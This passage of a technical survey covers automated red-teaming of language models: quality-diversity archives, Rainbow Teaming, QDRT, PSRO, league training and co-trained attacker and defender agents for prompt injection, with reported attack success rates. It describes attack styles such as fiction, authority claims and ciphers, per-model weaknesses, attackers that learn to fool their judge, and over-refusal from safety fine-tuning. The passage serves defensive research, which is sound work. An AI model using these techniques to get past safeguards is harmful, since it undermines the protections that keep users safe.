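For attacks, the features could be risk category and attack style, and performance could be the judge's score. For example, a grid could cross three risk categories (fraud, hacking, privacy) with three styles (fiction, authority, code) and start with three attacks. Coverage is the share of filled cells, and total quality, often called the QD-Score, is the sum of the stored scores.

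| Step | Attack mutated | New attack | Occupant of that cell | Result | Coverage | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Fraud/fiction 0.6, hacking/fiction 0.3, privacy/authority 0.2 | – | Stored | 3 of 9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | Fraud/fiction | Hacking/fiction, 0.5 | 0.3 | Replaces it | 3 of 9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | Privacy/authority | Fraud/authority, 0.1 | None | Stored | 4 of 9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Hacking/fiction | Fraud/fiction, 0.55 | 0.6 | Discarded | 4 of 9 | 1.4 |
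| 4 | Fraud/authority | Privacy/authority, 0.7 | 0.2 | Replaces it | 4 of 9 | 1.9 |

The attack stored at step 2 is nearly useless, and a search for the single best attack would have discarded it. Two steps later, a mutation of it becomes the best attack in the archive. In the earlier example of two framings that succeed 80% and 60% of the time, each framing would have its own cells, so both would stay in the archive however long the search ran.

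Coverage here counts every filled cell, even if the attack in it fails, so it is a weaker measure than the share of families with at least one success. Mouret and Clune note that some cells may stay empty, either because no solution with those features exists or because the search doesn't find one.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) brought this method to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their grid has ten risk categories and ten attack styles, so it holds 100 attacks. Each iteration picks a stored attack at random and a target cell, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the attack twice, once for the target cell's risk category and once for its style. *Rainbow Teaming* discards the result if its wording is too close to the original, which happens about 24% of the time.

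The judge then compares the target's reply to the new attack with its stored reply to the old one and decides which is less safe. It does this several times with the order swapped and takes a majority vote. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores partly because an attack with the maximum score could never be replaced.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the attacks in the archive drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and from Llama 3 8B, as judged by GPT-4. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a success. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed the method at 100 specific harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, they wrote 1,000 attacks and allowed four replies to each. The benchmark's own classifier counted 8 of the attacks as successful, and Llama Guard counted 66. PAIR, an earlier method in which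 a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, had only 1 success according to the benchmark's classifier and 14 according to Llama Guard, with the same mutator and twice as many prompts.

Reusing old attacks clearly helps. A version that wrote every attack from scratch was less successful, and so was a version that mutated attacks only within their own cells. The filter for similar wording matters too:

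| | ASR, share of archived attacks | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 |
| Without it | 99% | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the search copied a few very effective prompts into many cells, so a full grid does not guarantee 100 different attacks. Rainbow Teaming also files each attack under the style requested from the mutator, without checking that the attack uses that style. If the mutator is prompted for slang but writes another role play, the attack still goes into the slang column.

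### Attacking the fine-tuned model again

Samvelyan and colleagues also used their archives to train a defender. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 attacks. A larger Llama model wrote refusals for the attacks in 12 of the archives, and they fine-tuned the 7B model on these. They then tested it on the other three archives and ran a new search against it.

| Test of Llama 2-chat 7B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
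|---|---|---|
| 300 attacks from the held-out archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| New search, 2,000 iterations | 92% | 39% |
| PAIR attacks on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |

(GPT-4 judged the first two rows and Llama Guard the third.)

A stored archive, even one kept out of training, is a poor final test of a defender. The first two rows use the same grid, mutator and judge, but the first tests attacks that already existed, while the second uses a new search that could adapt to the new defender. Judged by the first row alone, the defender looks almost perfect, yet the new search could still fill more than a third of the grid with successful attacks.

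The 39% is still an improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and fine-tuning would lower it further, but they did only one round. The new search also used the ten styles that the model had trained on, so the experiment didn't test unseen families. The PAIR result is some evidence of wider robustness, though PAIR rarely succeeded even before the fine-tuning.

Part of the gain could also be over-refusal, because the training set contained no harmless requests. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and so did a reward model's rating of helpfulness. But Samvelyan and colleagues did not test the model on harmless requests written in the style of the attacks, where over-refusal is most likely.

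### Training attackers for different parts of the grid

Rainbow Teaming changes prompts and leaves the mutator's weights alone. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the grid to train the attackers themselves. Their method, QDRT, has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which makes 154 cells. Four copies of GPT-2 share the styles between them. At each step, an attacker receives one of its cells as an instruction and earns

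reward = P(assigned risk category) × P(assigned style) × judge's score

The two probabilities come from models that classify the reply and the attack. If they are 0.9 and 0.5 and the judge's score is 0.8, the reward is 0.36. If the attacker goes back to its most common style and the second probability drops to 0.05, the reward is 0.036, even though the attack works just as well.

The attackers start with randomly assigned styles. Every 400 steps, each attacker in turn gets the unclaimed style it currently produces most often. QDRT's underlying training method is a GFlowNet. Wang and colleagues organise its store of earlier attacks as an archive with several attacks per cell, so common styles can't push out rare ones.

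The table compares QDRT with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker. The last column is total quality divided by the number of filled cells.

| Target | Coverage, GFlowNet → QDRT | Total quality (maximum 154) | Mean score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 96% | 80.2 → 102.2 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% → 98% | 77.0 → 93.9 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% → 98% | 101.3 → 130.2 | 0.82 → 0.86 |

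Nearly all of the improvement comes from filling more cells, since the attacks in filled cells are about as good as before. Some of the improvement needs no reinforcement learning. An attacker trained only to imitate examples covered 60% to 73% of the grid, and 75% to 83% if its instructions named the cell to aim for. In tests on three smaller targets, several attackers beat a single one. Storing attacks by cell and assigning cells to the attackers each helped further.

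QDRT's reward uses the same labels that measure its coverage, so the evaluation could be circular. To check this, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles. Total quality fell to between 92 and 117 for QDRT and to between 72 and 92 for the GFlowNet, so QDRT kept most of its advantage. All the targets stayed fixed, and they did not train a defender on the attacks.

### Weaknesses that differ between models

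An archive also gives the trainer a map of a particular model's weaknesses. Mitra (2026) compared such maps in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*. The grid sorts attacks by six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. The search combines ready-made templates instead of asking a language model to write freely, so each attack's strategy is known exactly.

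GPT-4o-mini refused direct requests and role play but was vulnerable to hypothetical framing combined with a simple cipher. Gemini 2.0 Flash was vulnerable to direct requests in the same cipher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave evasive replies to everything, so every cell scored 0.4 and the search had no higher-scoring attacks to build on. GRPO similarly gets no training signal from a group of attacks that all get the same reward.

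The evidence is fairly thin. Every attack carried the same vague placeholder request, and the judge mostly looked for refusal phrases. When Mitra checked 50 replies by hand, about 12% of the judge's labels were wrong. The search also filled only 36 of the 216 cells, though many of the others were probably unreachable because the length of a template attack depends largely on its strategy and encoding. Trainers designing a grid should choose features that can vary independently, or unreachable cells will make coverage look low.

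A plain attacker also doesn't necessarily explore less. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared MAP-Elites with PAIR on a grid of 625 cells. On Llama-3-8B, the two covered almost the same area (63% and 61%). On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered far more of the grid (63% against 36%), but MAP-Elites found twice as many cells where the model misbehaved badly (146 against 73). On GPT-5-Mini, neither method found any such cell in 15,000 queries.

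### Using an archive in co-training

Samvelyan, Wang and Mitra all built their archives against targets that stayed the same during the search. In co-training, every defender update makes the stored scores outdated. Suppose a fictional attack entered the archive with a score of 0.9, and the updated defender now blocks it nine times out of ten. A new fictional attack that works half the time would still lose to the recorded 0.9, so the archive would keep the worse attack.

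The trainer should therefore rerun the stored attacks after each defender update and record the new scores. If the judge compares replies, as in Rainbow Teaming, the trainer also has to regenerate the stored replies, because they came from the old defender. Active Attacks, the GFlowNet method that retrains its target, avoids stale scores by emptying the attacker's store at each retraining, but the attacker then has to rediscover the attacks that still work.

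One attempt is too few to score an attack reliably. If ten candidates for a cell each work 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds on its first try. That attack would enter the archive with a perfect score that no later candidate could beat. Ten attempts for each of QDRT's 154 cells would take 1,540 queries, about as many as Tava's attacker needed for a single update.

In *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024) measured how much re-scoring helps. They tested it on a simple mathematical function and a simulated lunar lander, not on language models, and changed the conditions every ten iterations. Their main measure is the share of stored solutions that would keep a place in the archive if everything were re-scored. The low-compute method in the table re-runs some of the oldest solutions. If any of their results have changed, it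 also re-runs each stored solution before a new one competes for its place.

| MAP-Elites with | Mathematical function | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|
| No re-scoring | 73% | 59% |
| The cheap method | 87% | 74% |
| Full re-scoring after each detected change | 99% | 99% |

A trainer has an advantage over this set-up because they know exactly when the defender changes. But Gallotta and colleagues assumed that scores have no random noise, so any difference in score meant that conditions had changed. A language model can reply differently each time, so the trainer would need repeated attempts to tell a real change from chance.

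The trainer can use current scores to choose which attacks the defender trains on. Suppose four cells have success rates of 80%, 40%, 10% and 0%. Sampling evenly gives each cell a quarter of the training attacks. Sampling in proportion to success gives them 62%, 31%, 8% and 0%. This concentrates training on current weaknesses, but the defender may forget how to block attacks from the last cell because it never trains on them. Drawing half of the attacks by each method gives 43%, 28%, 16% and 13%, which seems a reasonable default. Samvelyan and colleagues in effect sampled evenly when they fine-tuned on whole archives, and they did not compare this with sampling by success.

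The trainer may also want to stop using queries on dead cells, where no attack works any more, but checking these cells less often is safer than deleting them. After thirty failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%, and a later defender may be vulnerable again. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a follow-up to Mitra's study, replayed stored attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that safety did not improve steadily from one generation to the next.

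Replaying old attacks is no substitute for searching for new ones. *CoDeL* (2026) co-trained an attacker and a defender on prompt injections, and the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When the attacker was frozen instead, the defender learned nearly everything it could from the attacks almost immediately. Unlike a stored prompt, which can't adapt to a new defender, a stored attacker model can at least write new attacks.

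*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a complete loop. The defender reads images as well as text. In each round, an evolutionary search rewrites the text of the attacks, partly by transferring the structure of a successful attack to a failed one from another family. Successful attacks go into a growing store, and the defender trains on the store together with harmless data. Shi and colleagues report that the defender became more robust on several benchmarks without refusing too many harmless requests. But the store has no grid, so one strategy could dominate it, and the procedure doesn't re-score old attacks when it adds new ones.

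| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Train the defender on an archive, then search again | Samvelyan and colleagues, one round |
| Repeat this over several rounds | Shi and colleagues, with a store but no grid |
| Re-score cells after the target changes | Gallotta and colleagues, outside language models |
| Aim the search at weak cells | Samvelyan and colleagues, against a fixed target |
| Choose between sampling evenly and by current success | Proposal |
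| Check dead cells less often | Proposal |

Each step is plausible, but no one has yet compared a defender co-trained with a full, regularly re-scored grid to one trained without the grid.

### Attacks outside the grid

The main objection to archives is that they only cover the features their designer chose. Samvelyan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. If the grid has no column for encoded requests, the mutator never receives an instruction to write one. Coverage can therefore reach 100% while a whole attack family is missing, and the 98% coverage that QDRT reached applies only to a grid with 11 styles.

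The attacker may still find an unlisted strategy by accident, but the archive can then fail to record it as new. QDRT's classifier has to choose one of the 11 styles, with no "other" option, so it puts a new strategy in whichever cell seems closest, where it competes with an unrelated attack. The archive discards the new strategy if it scores lower and stores it under the wrong style if it scores higher.

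Storing more attacks per cell, as *RainbowPlus* (2025) and QDRT do, helps a little because a second strategy in the same cell is more likely to survive. It also lets a small grid hold more attacks. Kwon and colleagues had to combine several runs of Rainbow Teaming to collect 1,024 attacks for a comparison because its grid was too small. But storing more attacks still doesn't encourage the attacker to look for strategies outside the list. Wang and colleagues point out that QDRT would work with any other set of features, but they leave it to future work to test how that choice affects the results.

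A more ambitious solution is to do without fixed features. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) tried this in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, with a method called Quality-Diversity Self-Play. A language model is given some stored strategies and their results, and writes a new one. The method then uses embeddings to find the most similar stored strategies, and the model judges whether the new one is really different. If so, it joins the archive; otherwise, it competes with its nearest neighbour and the better one stays. Dharna and colleagues argue that this goes further than learning features from the stored solutions, because learned features can only describe variety already in the archive.

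They tested it on Gandalf, a game in which the attacker tries to get a secret password out of GPT-4o-mini. Levels 3 and 4 filter the model's replies, levels 5 and 6 filter the attacker's messages, and level 7 combines all four filters. The table shows the median success rate over four runs:

| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and diversity | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
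| Improvement only | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Novelty only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| New attempts without feedback | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So an archive without fixed features can work, and it did somewhat better than pursuing only improvement or only novelty. Its lead over the other methods was statistically significant on a combined measure of quality and diversity, but that measure used the same embedding model as the archive, which may have favoured it. However, on Level 7, the archives held attacks that beat each of the four filters individually, but no single attack combined the tricks needed to beat them all.

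Dharna and colleagues then had the language model write new defences and tested them on 18 of the successful attackers. Within ten attempts, every method, including the one without feedback, produced defences that stopped all 18, so the archive made no visible difference to defence. The defences were filters and instructions written as code, which are much easier to patch than a model's weights, and the 18 attackers could not adapt in response.

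Open-ended features therefore only partly answer the objection, because the same language model proposes the strategies and judges whether they are new. Any strategy it never proposes will still be missing. For now, it seems sensible to keep a fixed grid, because its labels make collapse easy to see, and to give the "other" category a cell with room for many attacks. A strategy that keeps appearing there should get its own column. Reserved families have to stay out of both the grid and the archive, because a single stored example can produce many mutations.

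## Training against past and specialised attackers

An archive stores finished attacks. A trainer can also store the attackers that wrote them by saving a copy of the attacker's weights (a checkpoint) at intervals during training. A saved attacker can write new attacks for any goal and against any later defender. A defender's attacker population is the set of attackers, past or present, that it trains against.

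The usual reason for keeping past attackers is that training against only the newest one can go in circles.

### A game that goes in circles

Suppose the attacker can use three attack families, and the defender can learn three defences, each aimed at one family. The table shows made-up values of ASR, as a share of attempts:

| Attack | Defence against fiction | Defence against code | Defence against authority |
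|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Code | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Claims of authority | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Each defence stops its own family but leaves the defender wide open to one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Now suppose each side responds only to its newest opponent. The attacker starts with fiction, and the defender learns to block it, which brings ASR down to 10%. The attacker switches to code, and ASR rises to 90%. The defender learns to block code, the attacker moves on to claims of authority, the defender blocks those, and the attacker returns to fiction, which works again. Every defender update cuts ASR from 90% to 10%, so the training curves look excellent, but the defender never becomes harder to attack overall.

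Many co-training systems train each model against the newest version of its opponent. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, freezes the current attacker while the defender trains on its attacks.

Each defence has an ASR of 50% against an equal mixture of all three past attackers, so none beats the others. If the defender picks one of these defences at random for each conversation, every attack family has an ASR of 50%. The attacker then gains nothing by switching families, and the worst-case ASR falls from 90% to 50%.

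Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, reaches this mixture by having each side respond to the average of its opponent's past choices. After the attacker has used fiction once and code once, the three defences average 50%, 30% and 70%, so the defender picks the defence against code. The choices keep changing, but each one's share approaches a third over time. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to an equilibrium. However, the equilibrium is the average of many past defenders, and developers usually deploy one model.

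### What the analogy leaves out

In rock-paper-scissors every move loses to another, but a single language model can in principle learn to block all three attack families. If the defender learned to hold each family's ASR to 10%, the attacker would gain nothing by switching families, and the cycle would end.

Whether the defender learns the combined defence depends on which attackers it trains against. Against an attacker that uses only fiction, the combined defence and the defence against fiction both give 10%, so training doesn't favour the combined one. Against the equal mixture, the combined defence gives 10% and the others give 50%. Training against past attackers can therefore help even in a game that doesn't have to cycle.

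A language model will cycle only if something stops it from keeping the combined defence. It may forget, because the updates that teach it to resist attacks written as code also change weights it was using against attacks framed as fiction. A small model, or a low-rank LoRA correction, may not have the capacity to recognise every attack family. The combined defence may also increase over-refusal, since a model that guards against stories, code and claims of authority will refuse harmless requests more often.

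The penalty for over-refusal matters even if the model never forgets anything by accident. Suppose extra refusals from the combined defence reduce reward by c points, where one point equals one percentage point of ASR. Against a fiction-only attacker, the defender scores better without the combined defence whenever c is above zero, so training removes protection the defender doesn't currently need. Against the equal mixture, training keeps the combined defence as long as c is below 40.

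### How much cycling happens in practice?

A trainer can check for cycling, where the attacker rotates through old strategies, by testing saved attackers against saved defenders from the same run. Wallace and colleagues did this for GPT-Red on one type of prompt-injection task and found that later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender, old or new. Cycling would probably not produce such steady progress.

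The clearest measurement of cycling comes from *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote programs for Core War, a game where programs share one simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, a MAP-Elites search looked for a new program that beat the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues counted a cycle whenever champion A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Searching for programs that beat as many as ten past champions, instead of just one, led to 77% fewer cycles.

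A longer history clearly reduced cycling, but the programs became more robust at every history length, including a history of one. A program evolved against just one human-written opponent could beat or tie only 27.9% of human-written programs on average, and this share rose as the rounds continued. A defender might similarly become more robust by meeting a changing attacker, even if it only meets the newest version.

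Kumar and colleagues also found that independent runs converged. Over the rounds, programs from 96 different starting points became more alike in which human-written opponents they could beat, although their code stayed as varied as before. Similar convergence in an attacker population would mean several attackers using the same strategy in different words, though it would be welcome in defenders. The trend was weak and only visible across many runs. Core War programs attack and defend at the same time, so they are only a rough comparison for separate attackers and defenders.

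### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues published *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An oracle here is any training procedure that finds a good response to a given mixture of opponents. For attackers and defenders, the loop is:

1. Test every attacker in the population against every defender and record the results in a payoff table.
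2. Solve the table for an equilibrium mixture, in which neither side would gain by using its existing members in different proportions.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add the new models to the population and repeat.

The table applies this to the three-family game, adding one model at a time to keep the steps short:

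| Attackers | Defences | Equilibrium mixture | ASR | Next model to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Fiction | Only one choice each | 10% | Code attacker (90%) |
| Fiction, code | Fiction | All code attacks | 90% | Code defence (10%) |
| Fiction, code | Fiction, code | Attacks 67% and 33%; defences 33% and 67% | 37% | Authority attacker (77%) |
| All three | Fiction, code | Attacks 0%, 33% and 67%; defences 67% and 33% | 63% | Authority defence (23%) |
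| All three | All three | One third each | 50% | None |

The figure in brackets is the ASR that the new attacker would achieve, or the new defender would allow, against the current mixture. If the defender can learn the combined defence, doing so in the fourth row would bring ASR down to 10% instead of 23%.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of mixtures is from equilibrium. It adds up how much each side could gain by switching to its best response. When a fiction attacker meets the defence against fiction, the attacker could gain 80 points by switching to code and the defender could gain nothing, so exploitability is 80. It is zero in the last row of the table. With real models, the best response is only the best one found in a limited training run, so exploitability can look low because the new attacker was undertrained.

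Ordinary PSRO can add an attacker that is nearly the same as one it already has. In 2019, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues' *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proposed a variant in which each member of the equilibrium mixture trains only against opponents that it already beats or draws with. Each member therefore builds on its own strengths, and the members become less alike. However, *Pipeline PSRO*, from 2020, showed that the variant can fail to reach an equilibrium even in small games.

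### GRTS

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang et al., 2023) applied PSRO to language models. Its Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS) keeps one population of attackers and one of defenders, all based on a 3-billion-parameter chat model. Each conversation has three rounds. The first starts with a human-written prompt, and the attacker writes the prompts for the other two. A separate model scores the defender's replies, giving harmful ones positive scores.

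Each new attacker gets a bonus for being different from the others in the population. Ma and colleagues explain that earlier methods often compared attackers by their rows in the payoff table. In the three-family game, the fiction attacker's row is 10, 50, 90 and the code attacker's is 90, 10, 50. A second fiction attacker with new wording would have the same row as the first and get no bonus. GRTS instead compares the meaning of the attacks, which makes it easier for a paraphrase to count as new. The proof that GRTS converges also requires the weight on this bonus to shrink to zero.

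Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. The ASR of the human-written opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%, and attacks overall succeeded about 10% of the time at the end. Ma and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way, against one fixed opponent, and then matched them with GRTS models:

| Attacker | Defender | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against this attacker | −9.65 |
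| From GRTS | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | The same fixed defender | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | From GRTS | −6.90 |

The models trained against a single opponent did very well against it but badly against GRTS. However, the GRTS models also trained against opponents that kept improving, so the comparison doesn't show how much the population itself contributed.

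Attackers from later iterations transferred better to other models. In the third round of conversation with OpenChat, a 7-billion-parameter model, the attacker from iteration 12 succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 34% for the one from iteration 5 and 19% for one trained against a fixed defender. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the rates were 11%, 1% and 4% respectively.

The evidence on diversity is weaker. GRTS attackers stayed more varied than the attacker trained against a fixed defender, as measured by overlap in word sequences, but diversity still declined during training. The attackers in the population covered different topics, such as hate and self-harm, which are hazards and not attack families. The main experiments did not test the defenders on an attack family held out of training.

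Ma and colleagues found that payoffs spread out and then contracted during training, and they argue from this that the game is full of cycles in the middle of training. The pattern fits a theory about the shape of complex games, but payoffs can spread out and contract without any cycles. Counting cycles directly, as Kumar and colleagues did, would be better evidence.

### The AlphaStar league

PSRO trains every new model to do the same job, while a league also includes models trained only to find weaknesses in others. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in 2019 in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

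| Member | Opponents | When it restarts from its initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents and saved players from the whole league, with extra games against ones it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or older versions if it rarely wins | After beating all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit |
| League exploiter | Saved players from the whole league | With a 25% chance each time it adds a copy of itself to the league |

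A main exploiter only has to find a strategy that beats the current main agents, so it doesn't need to be a good all-round player. A frozen copy of it then joins the league, where the main agents train against it until that strategy stops working. Restarting the exploiter clears its old strategy so that it can search for another weakness.

For language models, the main agent would be the defender. A main exploiter would be a fresh attacker trained only against the current defender. A league exploiter would train against all the saved defenders and look for attacks that work on every one.

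The league also chooses opponents by difficulty. If w is a main agent's win rate against a saved player, the chance of meeting that player is proportional to (1 − w)²:

| Win rate | (1 − win rate)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% |

The main agent mostly plays opponents that usually beat it. A main exploiter that rarely wins weights opponents by w(1 − w) instead, which would give shares of 21%, 58% and 21%, so it mostly plays opponents near its own level and has some wins to learn from.

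Prioritising hard opponents is riskier in red teaming than in StarCraft, where the rules of the game determine who won. An attacker that has learned to fool the judge looks like a very hard opponent, so the defender could spend three-quarters of its training on attacks that don't work. Someone should read a sample of the attacks the judge marked as successful before giving an attacker that much weight.

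In AlphaStar's ablations, adding the exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. Agents trained by self-play against only the newest versions were rated nearly as high as those trained against a mixture of new and old opponents, but they were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions, a form of forgetting that can't be detected from the rating alone.

Nobody appears to have published a league for language-model safety in which exploiters train alongside the main models. The compute required may be one reason. AlphaStar trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and saved almost 900 players.

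### Several adversaries trained side by side

Saved checkpoints all come from the same training run. A trainer can instead start several attackers separately and train them at the same time. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues tested this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), where a simulated robot learns to move well while an adversary disturbs its movements.

The robot's policy remained easy for a newly trained adversary to exploit when it had trained against only one. Training against several adversaries, chosen at random, made it more robust and better able to cope with physical changes it had not trained on, such as different mass or friction. The main comparison was between one adversary and several, so the results support using a population more strongly than they support making it as large as possible. If the total amount of training is fixed, each of five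 adversaries gets only a fifth of the training that a single adversary would.

The test on new physical conditions is the closest match to a test on unseen attack families, but robot adversaries are easier to diversify than language models because they start from random weights. Attackers trained from the same pretrained model begin by using the same strategies most often. Different base models or starting instructions would probably give more variety than different seeds.

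### ARLAS and its past attackers

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ARLAS, a method that co-trains an attacker and a web agent on prompt injections and includes past attackers in the training. The agent holds made-up private details, such as a password. The attacker adds text to the web pages the agent reads and wins if the agent leaks any of those details. The agent wins if it completes its task without leaking any.

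The agent trains against an attacker chosen uniformly at random from all the checkpoints so far, while the attacker always trains against the newest agent. If the attacker also trained against older agents, it could earn rewards with attacks that only work on them.

On unseen web tasks from the benchmark used in training, ARLAS had a lower average ASR than the same method without past attackers. Wang, Li and colleagues then tested the agents on AgentDojo, a separate prompt-injection benchmark. The agents were based on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and all figures except those for the untrained model are averages over three seeds:

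| Version | ASR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS without past attackers | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG, adapted to this task | 5.4% | 26.2% |

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that training against a population is critical for generalisation. The SPAG result counts against this, because SPAG pairs the newest agent with the newest attacker and still reached 5.4%. But SPAG also uses a different reinforcement-learning objective, which may have compensated for not training against a population. In any case, the largest of these differences in ASR is little more than one percentage point.

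They also report that attacks became more diverse during training, measured as the average embedding distance among all attacks from all checkpoints so far. This measures the diversity of what the defender trains on, but any single attacker could still lack diversity. If three checkpoints each used a single strategy, completely different from the other two, the pooled distance would be about 0.67 even though each attacker had collapsed.

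### CoER, the closest thing to a league

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, keep past versions of both the attacker and the defender. Their defender uses tools such as email and shopping sites, and the attacker can inject text into several tool results during one task, changing its approach after seeing how the defender reacted. Both start from Qwen3.5-9B. Excluding clean tasks, the pairings are:

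| Attacker | Defender | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | Newest | 40% |
| Past | Newest | 25% |
| Newest | Past | 25% |
| Fixed templates | Newest | 10% |

The trainer uses up to four past models per role at a time. It saves a candidate every ten updates and considers changing the set every twenty. A new candidate holds one of the four places on trial until it has at least 32 scored attempts in each of seven task domains. After that, its chance of selection depends on its average reward.

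Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of this stage on 1,187 test cases. "Safe completion" means the defender finished the task and the attack failed. The last column shows the attacker's attack success rate (ASR) against the untrained model, counting only cases where the attacker had a chance to inject something.

| Who trained against past opponents | Defender's ASR | Safe completion | Attacker's ASR |
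|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Defender only | 28.0% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Attacker only | 27.5% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Every column improves steadily, but the defender's gains are small. Training both sides against past opponents prevented 25 of the 338 successful attacks. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Past defenders seem to have helped the attacker more than past attackers helped the defender. This is a reason to question ARLAS's choice to train the attacker only against the newest agent.

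Most of the final improvement came from a later stage, in which the saved attackers attacked two stronger models and the defender learned to imitate the examples where those models finished the task safely. ASR fell from 25.8% to 0.2%, averaged over three evaluations. When the examples came from fixed attack templates instead, ASR fell only to 9.0%. This suggests that saved attackers are useful for generating training examples, although Zhang and colleagues did not compare the whole population with the newest attacker alone.

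CoER has no exploiters during training, but Zhang and colleagues later froze the final defender and continued training an attacker against it. The attack success rate never rose above 0.6%. This test is less demanding than facing a league's main exploiter, because the attacker had already done most of its training in the same run and may have been stuck with strategies that the defender had learned to resist.

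### Choosing and paying for a population

A trainer has to decide how many past attackers to keep and how often to use them. Uniform sampling, as in ARLAS, favours old attackers because they are available for more iterations. Over fifteen iterations, the first checkpoint would supply about 22% of the defender's total training and the last only 0.4%. Reserving a fixed share for the newest attacker, as CoER does, avoids this. Giving half the training to the newest attacker and half to past ones would be a reasonable starting point.

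The trainer can sample past attackers evenly, or it can favour those with a high average reward, as CoER does, or those that often beat the current defender, as AlphaStar does. CoER's rule may pick attackers that all use the same successful strategy, and AlphaStar's needs up-to-date win rates. As with stored attacks, the trainer should still do some even sampling so that the defender does not forget how to handle older attackers.

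Saving attackers takes little storage if they are LoRA corrections to the same base model, but running them requires extra GPUs. CoER used 56 GPUs for co-training, 16 of which only ran past attackers and defenders. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this extra computation by keeping earlier attacks instead of earlier attackers.

A full payoff table requires even more attacks. At 208 attacks per pair, as in Tava's checks, a population of 15 attackers and 15 defenders would need 46,800 attacks, about as many as 30 attacker updates. Adding one model to each side would mean testing 31 new pairs, or 6,448 attacks. A trainer who only wants to detect forgetting can avoid most of this testing by running just the newest defender against all the past attackers.

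Exploiters add the most compute of these additions, because each one needs its own training run. Tava's attacker wrote 36,864 attacks over 24 updates, so five exploiters of the same length would write about 184,000. Training one only occasionally, for example when the main attacker's ASR has stayed near zero, would take much less compute. It would also give the trainer a separate test of whether the defender is robust or the main attacker is weak.

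AlphaStar's rule of restarting an exploiter once it wins more than 70% of its games may not suit language models, since a robust defender might never lose that often. A trainer could instead restart an exploiter when its success rate stops rising or when it has used up its training budget. Saving a copy of the exploiter before each restart lets the defender keep training against the attacks that exploiter found.

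Every attacker in the population also needs the filter for reserved families. A leak is harder to undo than with a single attacker, because each checkpoint saved after the leak may keep generating attacks from the reserved family.

### Many checkpoints of one narrow attacker

A large population of attackers can still produce few kinds of attack. An equal mixture of the earliest and latest successful attacks in Tava's runs would have about 4.0 effective families, compared with 3.8 for the earliest alone and 3.0 for the latest. Obfuscation and claims of authority would each still make up less than 1% of the mixture, because the attacker rarely succeeded with them at any stage.

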